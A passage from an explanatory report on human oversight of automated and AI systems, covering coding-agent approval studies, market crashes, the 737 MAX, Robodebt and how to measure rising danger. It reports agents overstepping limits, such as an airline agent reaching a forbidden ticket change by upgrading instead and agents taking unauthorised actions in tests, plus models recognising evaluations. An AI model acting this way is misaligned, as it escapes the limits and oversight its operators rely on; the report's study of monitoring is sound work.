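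The overhang is therefore hard to measure without knowing how serious a mistake would be. Some of it is probably real, because experienced users give the agent far more freedom than beginners do, and at least among Anthropic's staff, more freedom was associated with better results. But delegation can also exceed capability in some respects, as when Waymo's cars carried passengers on freeways before they could reliably recognise a closed lane.

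*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later study by outside researchers, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, which broadly matches Anthropic's finding of many short turns and a few very long ones. Users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns.

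The two studies disagree about whether the AI or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and described these pauses as a form of oversight. Baumann and colleagues found that the AI asked questions in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Their volunteers are early adopters and may not be typical users, but anyone can inspect their data, unlike Anthropic's.

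SWE-chat also shows that developers tended to delegate either nearly all of the coding or none of it. The agent wrote practically all the code that the developer kept in 41 per cent of sessions and none of it in 25 per cent, so an average share of machine-written code would describe few sessions well. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code grew from under 20 per cent in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months.

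Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This fits the gradual view, on which machines take over the narrower decisions and leave people the more general ones, although Claude was already making about 30 per cent of the general ones.

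None of these measurements, including approvals and interruptions, shows how carefully people check the finished work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an interview study that found four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits beforehand, planning together, watching the work, and reviewing it afterwards. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users in which 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones, but 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

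### The end of approval by default

Until the summer of 2026, Claude Code users had to approve every file change and command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which an automated check inspects each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. On 14 August this became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, but users who had already chosen a setting kept it.

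The company's reason was that approval had become a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were approving 97 per cent of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

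Bainbridge would have expected that decline. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, because they had nothing of their own to lose. The company that wanted to change the default also designed the experiment. Still, people would have to be several times more careful with their own projects to match the automated check.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than its settings suggest. The change in August, though formally large, therefore probably made less difference in practice. In SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent at a stable rate over eight months that included the first weeks of the new default, but the sample is too unusual to be conclusive.

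### Who decided the steps

Use of driverless cars has grown smoothly, even though regulators expanded permission in steps. Waymo began running some cars without a driver in Phoenix in 2017. In October 2018, California gave it the state's first permit to test such cars on public roads (Stumpf, 2018, *Waymo Issued California's First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads*). On 21 November 2025, the state extended Waymo's territory from parts of two urban regions to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo's weekly mileage across its cities then rose only from about 3.3 million to 3.8 million, because the permit did not add cars to its fleet.

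Withdrawal has been much more abrupt than expansion. A company needs years to build a fleet, but it can take every car off the freeway in a day, as Waymo did twice in 2026. The company and the regulator share these decisions. Waymo chose to stop in the other states, while the state regulator decided when the cars could return in California. How much a taxi may do without a human driver also varies by state. Tesla's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in Texas, but California requires a safety driver in each one in the San Francisco Bay Area.

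In software, the gradual changes came from users, who approved fewer actions and attempted longer tasks as they gained experience. The clearest sudden change came from the supplier, through a new default setting. A new default requires no new vehicles, so it can immediately reach every new session that uses the standard setting. Anthropic gave the administrators of large organisations more time to decide, then announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

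Anthropic did not need a regulator's permission to stop requiring its customers to approve each action. The company had set that rule itself, held most of the data on how people followed it, and sold the product that would now run for longer without them. When California judged Waymo's cars a hazard, by contrast, it could point to incidents on public roads that its own police had seen.

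## What happens when no person reviews a decision

In the earlier cost calculation, uncaught errors rose from 50 to 250 per 100,000 decisions when a company stopped reviewing a task. Customers experienced more errors, but the same kinds as before. Whether real failures follow this pattern depends largely on whether a machine's mistakes are independent of one another.

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 0.25 per cent of them wrong. If each error has its own cause, the system will make between about 220 and 280 errors in nearly every year. Now suppose it normally makes no errors, but each year there is a 0.25 per cent chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong. The average is still 250 errors a year, but on average 399 of every 400 years have no errors and one has 100,000.

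Review is worth much more in the second case. A reviewer who checks one decision in a hundred and misses one error in five would find the fault after about 125 decisions on average, and could then stop the system. The rule for ending review leaves out this benefit because it treats each decision separately. Official investigations of markets, aircraft and benefit offices describe several faults of the second kind and how people responded.

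### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Prices had already fallen that day because of the European debt crisis, and the value of buy orders waiting for these contracts had dropped by more than half since the morning. The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares.

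The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This is a bad rule in a panic, because volume can rise without any new buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If they then start passing the same contracts back and forth and the volume doubles, the program sells 1,800.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

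At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted trades in the contract for five seconds but kept accepting new orders. Duffy (2010) of CME, which runs the exchange, told the Senate that the market reopened at 1,056.75 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving buy orders time to arrive.

A second crisis then hit individual shares, and people played a larger part in it. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move so that staff could assess the situation. Some staff wondered whether the data were wrong, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market altogether. With hardly any buyers or sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

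Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers everyone was relying on. Putting people back in charge can therefore make a failure worse if they all step in at once and know very little.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares trading in the futures contract on the day of the crash with the three days before. The high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same pattern as usual, even while prices were collapsing. In a 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The sale was far too large for their programs to absorb.

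The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an earlier sale by the same fund, which combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes in May. But the market was already under stress in May, and the earlier programs also had better rules. A price limit might have prevented most of the damage without any human judgement.

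### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test the old function again.
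3. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
4. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the switch turned on the old code, which kept buying and selling because nothing told it that the orders were complete.

Four million trades resulted from 212 customer orders, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second. A clerk could have misread the same orders but could not have traded that fast.

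People at Knight could have noticed the problem. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code there too.

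Knight's staff were therefore watching but couldn't interpret what they saw. In the SEC's view, a second technician could have prevented the whole episode by checking the installation. Such a check happens before the software makes any decisions, so the speed of trading doesn't matter. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a system used leftover test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but didn't examine what else could send faulty orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013).

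### Below one second

Some price movements end before anyone could read an alert. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues found 18,520 such movements in American share prices between 2006 and 2011 (*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, 2012 preprint, published in a journal in 2013). In each one, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under 1.5 seconds.

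Johnson and colleagues then tested whether the sizes of these events followed a power law, in which the number of events above a given size falls by a constant factor each time that size doubles. Price changes over longer periods tend to follow this pattern. Events lasting at least a second fitted it well, but the fit broke down as they included shorter ones. They put the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and they concluded that below this range the market enters an "all-machine phase".

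Their explanation is crowding. In their model, traders choose strategies based on the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) strategies. If m is 10, a thousand traders have 2,048 strategies to choose from and seldom act alike. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so about 60 traders use each one and sell at the same moment.

The price data do not show who was trading, however, and Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found a simpler explanation when they examined 5,529 such events from 2007 and 2008 in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. In about 60 per cent of the events, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent, and a person could have placed that order. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events in 2008 and Apple shares had nine, apparently because the orders for Goldman shares had many empty price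 levels between them, so one large order could move the price a long way.

Braun and colleagues had data accurate only to the second. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis with much finer data from 2014 and 2021 and again found many events with one dominant jump. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before these events, which suggests that orders had become scarce. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) instead attributes mini flash crashes to market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges.

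The claim of a separate machine regime is therefore weak. The statistics do change at timescales below a second, but a shortage of orders could produce sudden jumps whether people or programs are trading. Still, even if a person starts such an event, no person can react in time to stop it, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

### Putting a pause back

After the 2010 crash, American exchanges began halting trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), these halts happened too often in large companies' shares, mistaken trades triggered some of them, and trading often restarted badly. From 2013 the exchanges replaced them with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a band of permitted prices and adds a pause in case the share's value has really changed (*LULD Plan*).

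The new system seems to help. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, SEC staff members Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found that large price moves that quickly reversed were less frequent under the new system than before any such protection existed. They also found some evidence that it worked better than the first version.

The rules for pausing trading faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when bad news from Asia hit American markets. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, published by the fund industry group ICI, says the rules moderated the fall but exchanges lacked a common procedure for restarting trading. FactSet, a financial data company, cites an SEC finding that 60 per cent of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows, which means many of them interrupted a recovery.

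A halt could also cause the panic it is meant to stop, if traders rush to sell before it begins. The evidence from March 2020, when the whole American market stopped four times, is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), which represents the exchanges, found that traders held back just before the halts and that prices were steadier afterwards. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that price falls seemed to accelerate as the market neared the threshold for a halt. Neither organization can show what would have happened without the halts.

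These pauses are themselves automatic, since a person would be too slow to order one. They suit markets because a share can usually go untraded for five minutes without much harm.

### One sensor on an aircraft

Pilots cannot stop an aircraft in flight while they decide what to do. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps up. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

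MCAS followed a simple rule, but each activation could move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. Boeing had originally planned a limit of 0.6 degrees, and the pilots' manual did not describe the function.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS, the automated system pushing the nose down, more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight also crashed after a false reading, killing 157 people.

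Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard, and its safety analysis assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020).

The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report, that crew used two switches to cut power to the tail motor, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. So human intervention could work, but it depended on a crew diagnosing the fault correctly amid several confusing alarms, much as Bainbridge had warned.

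Boeing's redesigned software compares readings from the two sensors and turns MCAS off if they differ by too much. MCAS can now act only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes improved the data MCAS uses and limited its control over the plane, but did not make it more intelligent.

### Debts and fraud scores

The next two systems caused harm over years. From 2016 the Australian government used a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find benefit recipients who had supposedly under-reported their income. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

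In an invented example of the method, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She truthfully reports no income for the other half and correctly receives the full benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. The scheme averages her $26,000 over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight, enough to reduce the benefit to zero. It then claims back all 13 payments, or $6,500.

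Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging would not be lawful. In 2017 members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected debts of this kind, but the government did not appeal, and it continued the practice until November 2019. Those tribunal members were in effect the reviewers who find a shared fault after a few cases, but they could cancel only the debts in front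 of them, not the scheme itself.

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A statistical model trained on past applications gave new ones a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), having a foreign nationality could raise the score, and the staff did not learn why an application had scored highly, so they could not check the reason it had been selected.

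The model's score helped to direct suspicion, but human decisions made that suspicion financially ruinous for parents. Officials interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. They also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, which required no model. A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), criticised ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

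### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate the decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then demand human intervention and contest the result, except where a law provides its own safeguards.

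Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, the bank in the loan example might seem able to avoid it by having a clerk sign whatever the model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions.

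The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain a refusal, because the scoring company would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. In this case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

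This test depends on what people delegate in practice, not on who signs. The court gave no figure for how often a human reviewer must overrule the score for the review to count as genuine, though a clerk who does so once in a thousand loans presumably falls short.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, which would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it instead.

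The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules apply unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision.

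When no person reviews a decision, finding errors depends more on complaints. This is cheap for organisations and may work well for a refused loan, which the applicant notices at once. It works less well for people who do not realise that a decision is wrong or cannot prove it. For example, many people who received Robodebt notices paid debts they did not owe.

### Which of these failures needs autonomy

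| Case | Time in which the harm happened | What the system could do unapproved | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of May 2010 | Minutes | Sell at any price | The most extreme trades |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Send orders without limit | Little, as most trades stood |
| MCAS | Minutes | Push the nose down repeatedly | Nothing |
| Robodebt | Years | Claim a debt | Payments, but not the distress |
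| Dutch benefits | Years | Mark a family for examination | Some of the money |

Speed ruined Knight, but Robodebt was slow enough that people could have stopped it on any working day for three years. Scale mattered most for Robodebt and least for MCAS, where a single aircraft was enough for a disaster. In each case the system or its users had more authority than the information justified, and the loss was worst where nobody could reverse the result.

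None of this required autonomy. A fixed rule can work quickly, apply to everyone and do irreversible harm. The Dutch model learned its own weights, but it only produced a score. In the other cases, designers had fixed every step, even if they had not foreseen how the steps would combine.

These cases also complicate the usual advice about when to leave people out of decisions. In *Automated decision-making*, Ivanov (2022) considers automation most suitable for quick, standardised, frequent decisions in a well-defined context, where a wrong decision does little harm. Any one of Knight's orders would have fit that description. The danger came from repeating the same error across millions of orders, and someone assessing only a typical order would miss it.

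Removing review can therefore cause new kinds of failure, even in systems with no autonomy. One fault can spread to every decision before anyone steps in, or programs can react to each other, as they did in 2010. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes a sudden swing in the market for American government bonds in October 2014, for which an official report found no clear single cause. So interactions among people and simple programs can be hard to explain, even when each program follows fixed rules.

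A system that chooses its own means would also be harder to constrain. Knight's trading code could not look for another exchange account after losing access to the first, and MCAS could not turn itself back on after a crew cut its power. A price limit or an off-switch works well on such systems because they cannot work around it. The airline agent got around a ban on changing a ticket by upgrading it, so blocking a single action may not stop an agent from reaching the forbidden result.

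## How to tell whether autonomous systems are becoming dangerous

To tell whether failures are becoming more common or more harmful, we have to compare one period with another, since a single disaster shows only that a system can fail badly. The number of incidents alone is a poor basis for the comparison because it can rise just because the systems are used more. Suppose software agents cause 50 incidents in one year and 100 in the next, while their use rises from 1 million tasks to 4 million. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 50 per million tasks to 25.

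### The rate and the total

A person about to give an agent a task and a company deciding whether a new version is safer than the old one both need to know the rate of harm. Total harm matters more to people who are harmed without having chosen the service, and to those who deal with the consequences. A hospital that can treat ten crash victims a day can't cope with twenty, even if the crash rate per mile has fallen.

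The effect on total harm also depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If people used to do the 3 million extra tasks and caused 60 incidents per million, they would have caused 180 incidents. The agents cause 75 at their new rate, so total harm has probably fallen, even though the number of incidents caused by agents has doubled. If nobody would have done these tasks, all 75 incidents are additional.

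An incident rate depends on how one measures exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. If incidents double while agents complete four times as many tasks, the rate per task halves. But if the average task also shrinks from 10 minutes to 5, the agents' working time doubles, and the rate per hour does not change.

An average can also hide a rise where it matters most. The same totals could break down like this:

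| Tasks | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 40 incidents in 100,000 tasks (400 per million) | 72 in 120,000 (600 per million) |
| Other | 10 in 900,000 (11 per million) | 28 in 3.88 million (7 per million) |
| All | 50 in 1 million (50 per million) | 100 in 4 million (25 per million) |

The high-stakes rate has risen by half. The overall rate fell only because most of the new use was in safer tasks.

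### Could it be chance?

Small incident counts vary a lot from year to year. A system might cause 5 incidents in one year and 15 in the next with the same exposure. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 20 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 2 per cent, so the rise is probably real.

When one period has more exposure than the other, an unchanged rate would put more of the incidents in that period. In the opening example, four-fifths of the tasks were in the second year, so an unchanged rate would have put about 120 of the 150 incidents there. The probability of seeing 100 or fewer would then be well under one in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall in the rate.

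Both calculations assume that incidents are independent, but one fault can cause many incidents. If ten of the 15 incidents came from a single faulty update, the second year had six separate causes, compared with five in the first. That difference is not evidence of a trend, though the ten incidents did as much damage as any others.

A record with no incidents has limits too. If the chance of an incident is p per task, the chance of none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that such a record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this equal to 5 per cent, which for small p is approximately

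p = 3 / n.

After 1,000 tasks without an incident, a system's true incident rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. In the earlier cost calculation, review was no longer worth its cost once the error rate fell to 0.25 per cent. To show that its machine was below that rate, a company would need about 1,200 consecutive error-free decisions.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

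Safety is easiest to demonstrate when a car has a perfect record. If a car's death rate were really 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car was safer. If the rate were only 5 per cent lower, it would need 215 billion. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

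Measuring the rate of more common events takes less driving. By the same method, Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would match the human rate for reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would match the rate for reported crashes. These milder events are only an indirect guide to deaths, because a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still make a rare fatal mistake.

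Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But the test requires that no one die during those miles and that the system stay the same throughout, and Waymo keeps changing its software. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that, because the test takes so many miles, people may be unable to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

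A researcher replying in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Developers take many precautions before a car drives anywhere, so he would rather ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose engineers know that a car is either half as deadly per mile as human drivers or twice as deadly, and it then drives 100 million miles without a death. Their confidence in the lower rate should rise to about 98 per cent if it was 90 per cent beforehand, or to about 84 per cent if it was 50 per cent.

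This reasoning is more realistic, but most of the confidence then comes from the engineers' earlier judgement, which outsiders may be unable to check. The researcher himself says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Rare large losses

A count treats a wrong refund and a fatal crash as equal. Here are two invented years with the same amount of use:

| Loss per incident | First year | Second year |
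|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90 incidents | 50 incidents |
| $100,000 | 9 | 7 |
| $10 million | 1 | 3 |
| Total number | 100 | 60 |
| Total loss | about $11 million | about $31 million |

The number of incidents fell by 40 per cent while the total loss nearly tripled. In the first year, one incident accounted for over 90 per cent of the loss. The rarest class of incident causes the most loss whenever severity grows faster than frequency falls from one class to the next. Each step down the table multiplies the loss per incident by a hundred but, in the first year, reduced the number of incidents only about tenfold.

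The incidents that matter most provide the least evidence. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of at least three of the four $10 million incidents falling in the second year, so the rise could easily be luck. Some dangers leave no record for years. A failure that costs $10 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, but there is a 90 per cent chance that it will not happen in the first ten years.

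People can judge a system's danger by what it is allowed to do, as well as by what it has done. If the owner of a payment agent raises its limit from $500 to $1 million per transaction, the danger has increased even if nothing has gone wrong yet, because the agent can lose far more in one transaction. Before either 737 MAX crash, anyone who knew how far Boeing had raised the limit on each MCAS movement could have seen the greater potential for harm.

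### More incidents or more reports

A published count includes only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that people report rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the count rises from 50 to 150 even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. Even long-established records have gaps. For example, some injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported.

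Three common causes of such a rise affect the data differently. More attention from journalists mostly adds minor incidents, because reporters would have covered the worst ones anyway. If reports triple while deaths stay the same, attention is a likely explanation, though minor incidents may really have become more common. A new legal duty to report should produce a jump on a known date, and only among the organisations the law covers. A wider definition of an incident is the easiest to correct for, since researchers can reclassify old records under the new definition.

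CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, currently receives mandatory incident reports only from civilian federal agencies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, a rule awaiting White House approval in November 2026 would require operators of critical infrastructure to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA's count would then almost certainly rise, even if systems had not become less safe. The agency also introduced a more detailed form that month, so comparisons of incident types before and after its introduction would have to account for the new questions.

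Definitions of an AI incident are widening too. In slides from May 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, proposed two categories: attacks on an AI system, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. A database that had recorded only attacks would grow at once if it added the second category.

Underreporting can also hide a rise in incidents. Companies that fear lawsuits may report less as their systems get worse, and unnoticed incidents go unreported. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security firm says AI companies have disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions, but that the real number is probably above 80. His count is informal, and his firm operates in this market, but a gap that large could create or hide most trends.

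### What to count

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator set on the task or weaken human oversight. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these limits can be explicit or implicit, and control incidents outside computing include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical equipment.

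An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An agent that sends money abroad because that seemed the quickest way to finish its task has caused a control incident, but not if it sent the money because a hacker hid an instruction in an email. These two problems have different remedies. But a company has to find the cause before it can classify the event, and the customer loses the money either way, so a full record should include both kinds.

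The definition also covers departures from instructions, not harm. Robodebt would not count, because it did what its designers intended, and neither would an agent that follows a bad lending policy. Many control incidents hurt nobody. Judging danger therefore requires separate counts of harm and of departures from instructions. Both need firm criteria, since two companies could easily disagree about which actions are "significant" or what an operator's implicit policy was.

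The same document defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses give earlier warning because there are more of them. If there are 50 near misses for every incident and the underlying danger doubles, near misses might rise from 100 to 200 while incidents rise from 2 to 4. The rise in incidents would happen by chance about a third of the time, but chance could hardly explain the rise in near misses.

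Comparing near-miss counts from year to year works only if the share that people notice stays the same, because better monitoring also finds more near misses. One way to check is to plant harmless test cases and see how many the monitors catch. If they catch half of the planted cases and find 100 real near misses, the true number is probably about 200. If they catch 80 per cent the next year and find 160, the true number is probably still about 200.

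Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* says a useful report should include the original task, the tools available to the agent, the limit it crossed, how people found out and what happened to outsiders. It also says the report should separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended. Incident counts also have to be interpreted in light of the test conditions. In July 2026, British government researchers saw unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but they had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary products fail.

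Tests can also make AI systems look safer than they are. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) treat AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of losing control. They say this behaviour now makes safety testing harder, partly because models can recognise that they are being tested. If models take fewer bad actions in tests, they may therefore have become either safer or better at spotting a test.

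### Six signs of growing danger

Six patterns would be good evidence that autonomous systems were becoming more dangerous in practice.

| Sign | Data needed | Who holds the data | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rising rate at fixed severity | Incidents above one set level of harm, and exposure in the same kinds of use | Mostly the companies that run the systems; regulators for some uses, such as taxis | The rise disappears under a constant definition, or comes from one fault that engineers have fixed |
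| Heavier severity | The loss or injury in each incident, and the largest loss the system's permissions allow | Operators, insurers, hospitals and courts | A single extreme case explains the change, or operators have since tightened the limits |
| Later detection | When each incident began, when somebody noticed and when it stopped | Operators and AI suppliers, and sometimes the victims | A new search turned up old incidents |
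| Less reversible actions | The share of actions that nobody can undo, and the time allowed for undoing the rest | Operators, and the banks, shops and other services where agents act | Delays and spending limits keep pace with use |
| Less review in high-stakes uses | The share of decisions that people check first, and the share of planted errors they catch | Operators | An automated check catches more planted errors than people did |
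| The same failure across suppliers | The cause of each incident in a common format, and the model or component involved | No single body; suppliers, customers and governments each have a part | Investigators find different causes, or other suppliers' systems pass when engineers replay the case |

None of these signs is proof on its own. If nothing has changed and the signs are independent, testing all six at the usual 5 per cent level gives about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. It is better to choose the measures and thresholds before looking at the data, because almost any record contains something that went up.

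Reported delays can't be combined into one trend if they measure different things. TechRadar's article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. The first figure measures detection, the second notification and the third confirmation. Recent incidents also tend to have short detection times, because those that take longer to detect haven't been found yet. Comparing the share of incidents found within 30 days would avoid this bias, as long as at least 30 days have passed since each incident and the searches were equally thorough.

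Reversibility is one of the few indicators a company can improve without improving its AI, for example by holding large payments for a day. In May 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on using software agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, as quoted by TinyFish, advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency. A company that put efficiency first would take on more risk even if its agents' error rate stayed the same.

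A fall in human review is a weaker sign of danger by itself. In Anthropic's own experiment, the automated check that replaced default approvals in Claude Code did much better than people. A fall in review is worrying when no better check replaces it and the stakes are higher.

Failures that hit several suppliers at once are hard to see in each supplier's own figures. If three suppliers each fail on one day in 100 for unrelated reasons, all three fail on the same day about once in a million days. If half of each supplier's failures come from a model that all three use, they fail together about one day in 200. Each supplier's failure rate is the same in both cases, but a hospital that uses one supplier and keeps the other two as backups is much less safe in the second case.

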